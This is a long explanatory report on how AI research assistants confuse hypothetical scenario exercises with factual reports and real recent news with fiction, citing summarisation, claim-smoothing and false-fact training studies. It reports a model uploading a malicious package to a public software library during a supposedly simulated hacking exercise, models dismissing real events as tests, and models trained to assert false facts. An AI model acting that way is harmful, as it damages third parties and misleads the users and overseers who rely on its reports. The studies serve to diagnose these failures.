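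In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which writes answers from search results, told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Ahdritz and Kleiman trace these answers to facetious Reddit posts and articles in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google then limited the use of satire and stopped showing AI answers for the queries that had caused the errors. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that those queries still produced no AI answer in July 2025. Blocking them prevents the bad answers but doesn't show that the model got better at recognising jokes.

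### Why models use sources they shouldn't trust

Models may repeat a detail when nothing else in their input contradicts it. This fits the summaries better than the stronger explanation that models copy whatever is in their input. A model that only copied would choose the wrong one of two conflicting documents about half the time, but o3 did so in less than 3% of the comparisons between Britannica and fan fiction. Some older models did show traces of indiscriminate copying. Llama 3.3 tended to favour the first document, and GPT-4o often favoured the last.

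Models' eagerness to answer explains the cases with a single source well. The fan-fiction story was the only document with a figure, and Google's system had almost nothing on eating rocks except satire. Eagerness doesn't explain the summaries, because the models already had a reliable document to write from. It also doesn't fit the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose assistants could finish their reports without the false documents. *DRNoise* found something closer to a habit of stopping at any direct answer, whether or not better evidence is available.

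Professional style makes a false document more persuasive. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, presenting the same conclusion as a paper instead of a social media post raised average adoption by 23.5 percentage points, compared with a 14.8-point difference between high and low institutional authority. The papers were also longer and more detailed, though, so style may not explain the whole increase. In *DRNoise*, of the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved, it switched to the false answer on 84% when the claim came from a trade review and on 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post, which was also worded more hesitantly. Replacing the trade review with an official audit report made no further difference.

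Medical research suggests the same thing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. The study found that safety filters couldn't reliably separate true claims from fabricated ones in familiar clinical language. Showing that the clinical wording was responsible would require evidence that the filters caught the same false claims more often in plain language.

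A professional appearance makes models more likely to repeat a source's claims, but it can't be necessary, since nearly every model repeated a budget figure from a short story. The lack of a contradicting source seems to matter more.

### From fan fiction to wargame reports

The low error rates for contradictions are little reassurance about the invented port report, because the data void around the blackout makes a search unlikely to return anything that contradicts it. The records that could refute it won't exist until June 2031. The closer comparisons are therefore the single-source task, where most models failed almost every time, and the summaries, where failure rates ranged from 7% to 79%. By contrast, when a scenario replaces a real figure with an invented one, an assistant may find both and have a conflict to resolve, as with Citrini's invented unemployment rate and the real one.

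The results about style and authority probably apply to wargame reports too, which is discouraging. These reports often look like any other official publication, and that kind of presentation influenced assistants most.

All three SMeL tasks reward models for ignoring fan fiction, but a model that ignored a port exercise report would lose reliable information about the players' decisions and the port's real container traffic. An instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources also might not stop the model from treating the exercise's blackout as real, because the publisher is trustworthy. None of these studies measured whether a model could keep using a source while stating which of its claims were hypothetical.

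They also did not test a label as specific as an exercise report can provide. A web address ending in fanfiction.net identifies the kind of site a document comes from, but the model has to work out what that means for a budget figure. A header on each passage could state exactly which events are hypothetical. Models may well follow such a header more reliably, but the grant-programme trace is a reason to test this on finished reports instead of asking models whether they understood the header.

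The defence of requiring independent confirmation would also need adjusting. It should lead an assistant to reject the claim that a blackout happened, because no first-hand source exists for it. But an assistant that required confirmation for the whole report would also reject the finding that five of six teams restored the cranes first, because the exercise report may be the only record of that. An assistant should therefore require confirmation only for claims about what happened to the port.

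## How the words "in this scenario" disappear while an answer is written

A research assistant can read the port report's foreword, write a correct note about the blackout and still produce a false sentence, because it rewrites the note several times before anyone sees the result. No one seems to have measured how often this rewriting removes a scenario condition, but researchers have measured related losses, such as "may" becoming "will" or a finding about one group becoming a finding about everyone.

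### From the page to the executive summary

In the same invented example, suppose someone asks how long cyberattacks disrupt ports. The assistant finds the exercise report and a terminal operator's account of a real attack that stopped the operator's work for three days.

| Stage | Text | Where the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| Page | "On 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days." | In the foreword, many pages earlier |
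| Reading note | "In the scenario of a March 2026 exercise, the port loses power for nine days in June 2031." | In the sentence |
| Merged notes | "Length of disruption: three days (terminal operator's incident report); nine days (port exercise report)." | Only in the name of the source |
| Draft paragraph | "Cyberattacks have disrupted ports for between three and nine days", with links to both sources | Gone |
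| Executive summary | "Ports should expect a cyberattack to disrupt them for up to nine days." | Gone, and the supposition is now a forecast |

The condition disappears between the merged notes and the draft. The notes still contain the words "exercise report", from which a careful writer could restore it. The draft replaces those words with a link and uses one verb, "have disrupted", for both figures, so both seem to describe real events. Each linked source contains its figure, so a check that the citations support the sentence could pass it.

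Shortening makes this more likely because the condition is easy to cut. The reading note has 18 words, and the first eight hold the condition. Without them, the sentence is still grammatical and gives the port, the date and the number of days. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes this as a general problem. An omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, so the source can support every sentence in the summary even when the summary lacks a condition that the source's meaning depends on.

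The words "in this scenario" can also disappear when a writer merges a hypothetical figure and a factual one into a range such as "three to nine days." A range only makes sense if both ends are the same kind of thing, so the writer has a reason to ignore the difference. Readers then can't tell from the sentence which end was hypothetical.

An editor or a prompt that enforces a confident house style may also cut "in the scenario" by treating it as a hedge, like "perhaps". A hedge expresses how sure the writer is, whereas "in the scenario" identifies which events the sentence is about. Adding a hedge can't replace the lost phrase. "The port may have lost power for nine days" is still wrong, because it presents an outage in the scenario as a possible real one.

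### Lost qualifiers in summaries of research

Models often drop the words that limit a scientific finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Model summaries were nearly five times more likely than human ones to overgeneralise. Companies have since replaced these models, but the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so their replacements may not be better.

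Dropping "in the scenario" from a summary does more harm than dropping "in mice". A claim about people that is based on a finding in mice still has some evidence behind it, but there is no evidence that the scenario's blackout happened.

Some overstatement is already in the part of the document that the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion made the weakest claim in six of the eight journals, while the sections were about equally confident in the other two, which covered the humanities and social science. An assistant that can open only the abstract will therefore often miss the most cautious version. The ratings came from one model and the journals from one publisher,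 and Thelwall didn't test any summaries. Exercise reports could have a similar problem if their executive summaries describe what "the attack" exposed without repeating that it was hypothetical.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested models on texts designed to make them drop qualifiers. They had a model write fictional financial news full of phrases such as "pending final review", where changing "may acquire" to "will acquire" would change the meaning. The texts were part of a set covering ten kinds of mistake, and the results don't include a separate rate for lost qualifiers.

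The set casts doubt on a common way to catch errors, asking a model the same thing several times and looking for disagreement. In 99% of the cases where a summary contained a mistake, the researchers' method counted all the repeated summaries as having the same meaning. It grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which may not reflect a change from "may" to "will". So the models may have repeated the same mistake, or the method may have missed differences between their answers. Either way, agreement between several summaries of the port report wouldn't show that they had kept the condition.

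### Claim smoothing

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied overstatement in full research reports with many sources. They call a claim smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, is at least partly supported, and is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

To measure this, a model picks out a report's main conclusions and searches every cited document twice for each one, once for support and once for limits and counter-evidence. GPT-5 then scores each conclusion from 1 (a reasonable summary of the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 means an important qualification is missing, and 4 means a major distortion. The table gives results for 65 questions about AI research.

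| System | Conclusions scored 3 or higher | Conclusions scored 4 or higher | Cited pages the system opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | unknown |

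These percentages are approximate. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and GPT-5 matched one of them about as often. That person agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or higher. The ranking is more reliable, because two other models used as judges put the three systems in that sample in the same order.

The last column helps explain how a model could miss a label in a foreword. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. The two Claude models may have received more text than their figures show, because their search tool returns encrypted page content, which the researchers couldn't inspect. QUEST could also have missed the label despite its high figure, because a separate model read the pages and returned only extracts relevant to a stated goal.

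Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each model had cited, and instructed them to state the conditions behind each result and not to combine findings into a stronger conclusion. On 61 questions, the share of conclusions scored 3 or higher fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect on Luna, whose share fell only to 26% with the instructions and to 23% with the documents. Models need the text to find the conditions, but they often leave conditions out even after reading them.

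The test measures whether claims are too strong or too broad, but it isn't ready to measure whether they have lost a scenario condition. It scores only a report's main conclusions, so it could miss a blackout figure in the middle of a paragraph. When it extracts these conclusions, it keeps hedges and limits but removes phrases such as "according to ...". A correct sentence that began "According to the scenario of a 2026 exercise" might therefore lose its condition during the test and score badly. The search for counter-evidence is more promising because it reads each cited document in full and could find the port report's foreword.

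### Errors that later stages pass on

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced mistakes through three open-source research assistants that divide the work among several models. They compared sentences from each stage with the text that stage had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if that text didn't fully support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, across 20 research questions.

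| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summary of one page | not used | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of all pages from one search | 62.0% | not used | not used |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft report | not separate | 61.6% | not separate |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summaries of one page were much more reliable than notes that could combine several. In MS-Agent, the small model GPT-5 nano wrote the one-page summaries, while the larger GPT-5 mini wrote the notes and made about fifty times as many mistakes, so the difference isn't due to a weaker model. Citation rules don't explain it either, since 92% of the mistakes in those notes were unsupported statements. GPT-5 mini also labelled the sentences, and it agreed with human judgements on 76% of 50 sentences, which is accurate enough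 to show so large a gap.

The model that wrote the final version introduced 84.7% of the mistakes in AI-Q's finished reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. In AI-Q, about 70% of that model's mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than unsupported statements. Such a mistake can also hide that a claim is hypothetical. In the draft of the port paragraph, the words "exercise report" named the source and were the only remaining sign that the claim described a scenario.

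Other mistakes began earlier, and later stages repeated them accurately. In one AI-Q run, a search tool summarised news about a new US Space Force office and added commitments to share tracking data, which none of the pages mentioned. The research note repeated the commitments with links to those pages, and the final report summarised the note correctly. In another run, a note contained an invented procedure for scheduling changes in a Google computing service. The final report shortened it to a vague statement that sounded more cautious and still linked to Google's real documentation.

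A reading note that left out "in the scenario" would have the same effect. Every later stage could copy the blackout accurately, so comparing each one with the stage before it would reveal no error. Even checking against the original page might not reveal the mistake. The closest category in the study is extracts that have lost necessary context, which accounts for the 3.8% and 6.4% in the first row. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how many of those extracts, if any, came from hypothetical material.

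Replacing AI-Q's research notes with the raw extracts raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the final writer not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gains could be smaller. But raw extracts could make the port problem worse, because the extract would contain the exact sentence about the blackout, while the discarded note may have been the only text that described the blackout as hypothetical.

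### Questions that presuppose a prediction

The wording of a question can also lead a model to drop a condition. "What does Citrini predict for 2028?" assumes that the firm made a prediction, although the firm denies this at the start of its memo. Answering "Citrini predicts 10.2% unemployment" repeats the assumption. To answer correctly, a model has to correct the assumption before giving the figure.

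Singha Roy and colleagues noticed a similar effect with comparisons. When a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, systems tended to pick one and drop qualifications that would have weakened the case for it. The researchers observed this in examples and didn't test the same questions in neutral wording.

*AI Driven Economic Collapse by 2028*, a web page marked as generated by AI, records a good answer from an unnamed model to the question "What does Citrini Research predict about 2028?" The answer first describes the memo as fictional and "not a firm prediction or base-case forecast". It introduces the unemployment and share-price figures with "In this hypothetical scenario" and repeats near the end that they aren't the firm's official forecast.

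Other parts of the page are less clear about what is hypothetical. The title leaves out the condition, and a search result or list of links may show only the title. The bullet points are in the present tense, so "U.S. unemployment rises above 10%" would look like a forecast if someone copied it alone. The reply also mentions declines of "up to 57% in related discussions". That figure is the actual fall in the 2008 crisis, but the reply presents it as a vague estimate of what might happen in 2028.

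This single answer shows that a model can correct the question, but not how often models do. The case was also fairly easy, because the memo's denial is in its first lines. The question "How long was the port without power in 2031?" would be harder, because the denial is in a foreword that the assistant may not have read. A research assistant can also create the problem itself by turning a neutral request about port security into a search for "duration of the 2031 port blackout".

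### A note that keeps the status

US intelligence analysts follow a rule that could serve as a model for better notes. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) dates from January 2015, according to an index kept by the Federation of American Scientists. It requires a "source descriptor", a short account of whatever affects a source's quality or credibility, such as its access to the facts, its expertise or its possible bias.

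Under the directive, descriptors should preferably appear in the main text. If an analyst writes "according to ...", the descriptor should be in the text too, clearly attached to that source. Analysts should also use one when the information concerns a very different time from the publication date, which would cover a 2026 report about events in 2031. And they should cite the most original source available, so they would cite an exercise report rather than a news story about the exercise.

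A descriptor alone wouldn't prevent a status error, though, because it records how far to trust a source. The port report might deserve a very good descriptor for its experienced authors, direct access to the players and careful records, even though the blackout wasn't real. Descriptors can also disappear, because the directive requires analysts to remove sourcing information before they release a product to the public. The directive also contains no evidence that its rules reduce mistakes.

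An assistant's notes therefore need a separate field for status. The note below covers the blackout.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Report on a March 2026 port exercise, original PDF |
| Notice | Foreword: "The cyberattack and its effects are hypothetical." |
| Exact wording | "On 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days." |
| Kind of statement | In-scenario statement |
| Status | Supposition |
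| Dates | Published 2026; event set in 2031 |
| Evidence from outside the scenario | None found |
| Wording to use | "The designers of a March 2026 exercise assumed a nine-day blackout." |

The first two fields apply to the whole document, and the assistant fills in the others separately for each statement it may use. For the teams' decision to restore the cranes first, the kind would be "statement about the exercise" and the status would be "record".

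Developers could build on the structured notes in MS-Agent. Hirsch and colleagues say these notes list contradicting evidence and rate the quality of sources, though the fields they mention don't include status. One risk is that a final report may cite a note's internal code, which is useless to a reader, instead of the source. Their study found that MS-Agent's reports sometimes did this.

The note above has about 70 words, or 90 tokens, so notes on 40 statements would take about 3,600 tokens, less than a third of the port report's 12,000. In a test by Singha Roy and colleagues, short quotations with comments were at least as useful as whole documents. Luna revised its reports using either about 117,000 tokens of cited documents or 11,000 tokens of extracted evidence, and its score for overall quality rose by 4.1 points with the documents and 4.4 with the extracts. The revised reports were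 about twice as long as the originals, but revising without new material had already made them 1.6 times as long.

Conditions also make sentences longer, and repeating "in the scenario of a March 2026 exercise" six times in a paragraph is tedious. Stating the condition once per paragraph is easier to read, but the other sentences can then be mistaken for fact if a later stage copies them separately. The wording in the note avoids some of this by making the designers the subject of the sentence. It has 11 words instead of 18, and cutting "The designers of a March 2026 exercise assumed" leaves only "a nine-day blackout", which isn't a sentence. A model could still rewrite it as an event, but not just by deleting words. No one seems to have tested whether this wording survives summarising better.

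### Checking the finished sentences

Before delivering its report, the assistant should compare every sentence that has a citation with the matching notes. If a note is marked "supposition", the sentence must make that clear. If a sentence combines notes with different statuses, the assistant should separate them. The draft about ports would become: "One real attack disrupted a terminal for three days, and the designers of a 2026 exercise assumed nine." That is eight words longer than the false version. In the executive summary, it is better to leave out the nine days.

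The check should include titles, headings, tables and the executive summary, even where they have no citations. Hirsch and colleagues left tables out of their analysis, and the title was the least carefully worded part of the Citrini page.

Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary depends on a particular fact in its source by replacing that fact with alternatives, leaving the summary unchanged, and measuring how much the summary's probability under a model falls. For the port report, a developer could change "hypothetical" to "real" in the foreword. If the summary's probability hardly changed, the summary had probably failed to convey that the scenario was hypothetical. The researchers tested the method on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries with four open-weight models. Applying it to a scenario notice would be new.

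Checking an answer against the assistant's notes won't catch errors in the notes themselves. If the assistant missed the foreword and recorded the blackout as a "record", the false sentence would pass the check. The note should quote the scenario notice and give its location, so that a person or a second model can confirm the status in the original document. If the assistant found no notice, it should record which parts of the document it read.

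## When models treat real reports as hypothetical

Most remedies for status errors make an AI system less likely to accept what it reads, which can lead it to treat real reports as hypothetical. A real event that happened after a model's training data ended looks much like a scenario because it is unfamiliar, may be surprising, and has a date in what the model treats as the future. A rule that rejects documents with these features will catch some scenarios but also reject recent news.

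### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Barrett interviewed for an article, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* (2026) that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims otherwise probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

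All four systems could search the web, but chatbots don't search for every question. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that searching is slow and expensive, so software determines which questions need it. Wired used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2024, so without a search it had no information about the raid. Claude and Google's chatbot almost certainly did search, since the event was only hours old.

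Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. CJR disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had been inconsistent about when it searched. Marcus got better answers from ChatGPT than Barrett had a couple of hours earlier, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Old training data can explain what a model says when it doesn't search, but not why a product that advertises live search failed to use it.

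Perplexity's mistake may have come from a safeguard. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore used less computing power on the answer, which may have relied on old data. The flag may have been meant to catch abusive traffic rather than false news, but it led to a worse answer to a question about a real event.

Searching didn't always prevent the mistake. In an article dated 5 January, Republic World (2026) put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed Maduro's capture, while ChatGPT drew on news articles about it and still described it as speculative. As late as April, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduced a long argument with ChatGPT about Maduro, though one user's conversation is little evidence of how common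 the problem was by then.

### A real test retold as fiction

Two retellings of Wired's test repeated the chatbots' mistake. On 4 January, a blog post signed "Irshad", *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026), described the test as an experiment with a "hypothetical, fabricated news event" and called ChatGPT's denial "factually correct". The post says that Claude summarised the morning's events from numerous news sources, but adds "as they would have been reported if real". It also calls late 2025 "a future date", although it was published in January 2026. Nobody has established how the mistake arose. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* also describes the capture as a "fabricated scenario" that Wired had devised.

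This version reverses the test's result. If the capture had been fictional, ChatGPT and Perplexity would have passed by denying it, and the other two would have spread false news. Irshad overlooks this and praises Gemini for confirming an attack that, according to Irshad's own post, never took place.

A research assistant looking for evidence on how chatbots handle fake news could cite either page, and checking whether the page supported the claim would reveal no problem. The two pages might seem to confirm each other, though both are based on the same Wired article. The assistant would have to read that article or look up whether US forces had captured Maduro to discover the mistake.

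### Why recent events look like fiction

If a model's training data ends in December 2024, every document in it that describes events in 2026 is a forecast, a plan, a scenario or a story. The model can therefore learn the rule that past-tense accounts of 2026 are imaginary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training data contain 1,000 such accounts, all imaginary. A search in late 2026 might return another 1,000, of which 990 are factual, and the rule would be wrong for 99% of them.

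Google's Gemini 3 often reasoned this way. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports that it dismissed the news articles he showed it as fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. The model had no internet access at first. It accepted the date and apologised once it could look things up, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025).

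Live search didn't always convince models that current events were real. In February 2026, jefftk asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War (*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, 2026). The model answered correctly, but its reasoning about the news stories it found included the line: "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." In response to a question about the vice president hosting a podcast from the White House, the model reasoned that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing it. jefftk found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a test that looked only at answers would have missed most of this. In a long report, though, the same mistake could easily have led the model to label a true statement "hypothetical".

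Telling the model the date did not solve the problem in at least two cases. In the podcast example, the model treated the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked Gemini 3 for help with a nonfiction newsletter. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 edited the text as fiction, partly because it treated that date as being in the future and partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5.

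Old training data alone doesn't produce this disbelief. Google DeepMind's interpretability team measured how often models doubted that it was 2026 when asked to summarise 800 documents dated that year. The team started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They trained it on 10,000 prompts, varying which models wrote the answers. It became sceptical about the date when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from several models outside the Gemini family. The underlying model had the same old data each time, so the difference came from the example answers.

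Gemini's answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts mentioned dates. Replacing those answers with another model's removed the disbelief, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The problem may not be unique to Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reports a quick test in which Google's smaller Gemma models didn't doubt the date much more than Alibaba's Qwen did.

A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the disbelief was a side effect of defending the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Such attacks often try to convince a model of something strange about its situation, so training against them might teach it to distrust strange but true news. Nobody seems to have tested this guess. If it is right, training models to spot scenarios could have the same side effect.

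Unfamiliar content can also make models stop accepting true statements. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after showing the models 100 statements that were neither true nor false. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used newly invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The table gives the share of previously accepted true statements that the median model no longer accepted. Each range covers two sets of added statements.

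| Subject of the statements | After well-known fiction | After newly invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Where cities are | 17–27% | 51–53% |
| What words mean | 29–34% | 49–67% |

A page about a new event also contains many names that a model has never seen, so it might have a similar effect, but Dies and colleagues didn't test that. Their unfamiliar statements were all invented, and the models had to choose one of three answers without searching for evidence.

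The same misjudgement does more damage when a system can act. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a hacking exercise. The model had been told that the exercise was simulated and offline, but it was connected to the internet. When shown the evidence from that run one piece at a time, the model judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run it clearly did so in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The company's earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), mentions that the model took the year 2026 on the systems' calendars as proof that the environment was staged.

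### Real findings inside an exercise report

In a less obvious form of the reverse error, a research assistant can correctly recognise the invented port report as a scenario exercise but then dismiss everything in it. Suppose an insurer asks who may order a manual restart at the port after a cyberattack. The assistant finds the report's conclusion that the recovery plan names nobody, notices the foreword, and answers that the only source is hypothetical. This is a mistake because the report describes the port's real plan, even though the attack was hypothetical.

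| Statement in the port report | Answer that wrongly dismisses it | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The port handled 2.1 million containers in 2024. | "No real traffic figures are available." | The port's own statistics |
| Five of the six teams restored the cranes first. | "The teams' decisions were hypothetical." | The exercise report and the organisers' records |
| The recovery plan names nobody who may order a manual restart. | "The gap exists only in the scenario." | The recovery plan |

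The last mistake could do the most harm. If the assistant had reported the blackout as real, somebody would probably have noticed the error, because people would know about a nine-day blackout at a large port. Nobody is likely to notice that a name is missing from a plan until they need it. The state agency in Rubel's homeland security game would have lost the same kind of finding if it had dismissed the legal requirement along with the imaginary disaster.

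Some sentences combine a supposed event with a real finding. A report might include this sentence: "On the second day of the blackout, the harbour master discovered that the recovery plan named nobody who could order a manual restart." The blackout and the discovery belong to the scenario, but the gap is real if the players were working from the port's actual plan. If they used a simplified plan written for the game, the designers might have invented the gap. An assistant that can't open the real plan should look for a statement of which documents the players used. If they used the real plan, the assistant can present the gap as the report's finding and shouldn't weaken "names nobody" to "might name nobody" just because the blackout was imaginary.

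A badly worded scenario label makes this mistake more likely. A header that says only "HYPOTHETICAL" can lead the model to dismiss the container figure and the recovery plan along with the blackout. The longer header suggested earlier avoids this by specifying which events are hypothetical.

### Settling a doubtful case

Suppose that in June 2031 a real cyberattack cuts off the port's power for four days. A model that learned about the 2026 exercise in training might mistake the news for another copy of the scenario. A real emergency can resemble an earlier exercise without being connected to it, as happened after Event 201. The model should use independent reports, dates and the original publisher to judge whether the attack is real, regardless of what it remembers.

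The assistant should look for reports from sources that would have observed the blackout directly, such as the electricity company, shipping lines that diverted vessels and reporters at the port. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the event, and that each independent report is 20 times as likely to appear if the event happened. Three such reports multiply the odds by 8,000, making them 8 to 1 in favour. If all three are copies of one report, they count once and the odds are still 50 to 1 against. A model that treats a date after its training as proof that a report is fictional has in effect set infinite starting odds against the event, so no number of reports could change its answer.

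Agreement between opposing sides is especially strong evidence that a report is factual. Republic World reports that both US and Venezuelan officials confirmed Maduro's capture, and the two governments had little reason to agree on a false story.

Fake material about an event doesn't show that the event is fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) found forged pictures of an operation that the White House had confirmed. One image showed soldiers escorting Maduro, and PolitiFact traced it to a user who said he had made it with AI. Authentic photographs showed agents who weren't in fatigues. An assistant should reject the forged picture and still report the capture.

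When the assistant compares dates, it should take today's date from a reliable clock. Whether something happened doesn't depend on when the assistant's training data ends. News of the real blackout would have appeared during or after June 2031, whereas the exercise report came out five years earlier. A later repost of the scenario would probably still describe a nine-day blackout rather than the four-day one in real news.

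For the blackout, checking the original publisher means reading the port authority's own announcements as well as the exercise report, so that the assistant can detect that they describe different events. For a retold news test, it means going to the outlet that ran the test.

If the assistant still finds nothing, it should say what it searched. A lack of online reports is evidence against a large event only if the assistant has looked for them, and even then it is weak evidence in the first hours. A chatbot that couldn't search on the morning of 3 January could have answered, "My information ends in September 2024, and I haven't been able to check today's news." Perplexity accurately stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but then wrongly told the user that the news was probably misinformation or a hypothetical scenario.

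## Training models to attribute statements by status

A model trained to track whether a statement comes from a scenario exercise or a factual report would depend less on warnings in its prompt and checks on its finished sentences. But training can also do harm, because a model absorbs claims from the documents it trains on, and labeling a document does surprisingly little to prevent this. Labels seem to work better when the training also includes questions that the model can answer correctly only by using the labels.

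### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught false facts to language models. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The 24 facts ranged from the absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to the plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Except with the most implausible facts, the models usually kept asserting a false fact when another model argued against it, and they used it in related tasks.

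The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer notice also listed the false claims. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false. But training on the documents changed what the models believed. The notices weakened belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the rest. A sillier notice, which gave the document's origin as "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

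Belief also stayed about the same whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none, though replacing technical language with everyday language reduced it somewhat.

Training the model to pretend did prevent the false belief. The researchers replaced the documents with chats and began each one by telling the model that the facts were false but that it had to act as if they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer showed the false belief. Telling the model that the facts were false, without the instruction to pretend, didn't prevent the belief in chats, and the instruction worked less well with documents. The researchers think the model probably learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged.

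Training a model to pretend may, however, make it misaligned, meaning prone to behaviour its developers wouldn't want. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models to assert false facts and never admit that they were false. The models whose internal activity most strongly favoured the true fact were also the most misaligned. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to avoid training a model to present a scenario as real. An answer that begins "In the scenario" doesn't require the model to pretend, because it is true.

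Nobody seems to have run these experiments with scenario exercises, but the results suggest that a notice may not stop a model from learning a scenario's events as facts. Those events are more like the plausible facts than the absurd ones, because designers try to make scenarios believable. If the events are set in the future, nothing in the training data contradicts them. The experiment's notices also appeared at the top of every document, but if a developer split up the port report for training, most of the pieces would have no label.

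The amount of text also matters. In the experiment, false beliefs typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about one fact, or one to five million tokens. The port report has about 12,000 tokens, so it would probably have little effect on its own. The danger is greater for a scenario that thousands of web pages retell, as they may with the Citrini memo. But some of those pages call the memo fiction, whereas the body of every document in the experiment supported the false fact.

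### Source labels in training data

The notices may have failed because nothing in the training depended on them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2023) showed that a model can learn which label to trust when its training depends on the labels. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a small model on definitions that linked each alias to a person. Every definition contained one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and those with the other never did.

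The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions, and it learned more from those with the reliable string. The difference was small, though it grew with the size of the model, and the strings could have got their meaning only from the earlier training. When asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did even better on definitions with a string it had never seen before, which the researchers couldn't explain.

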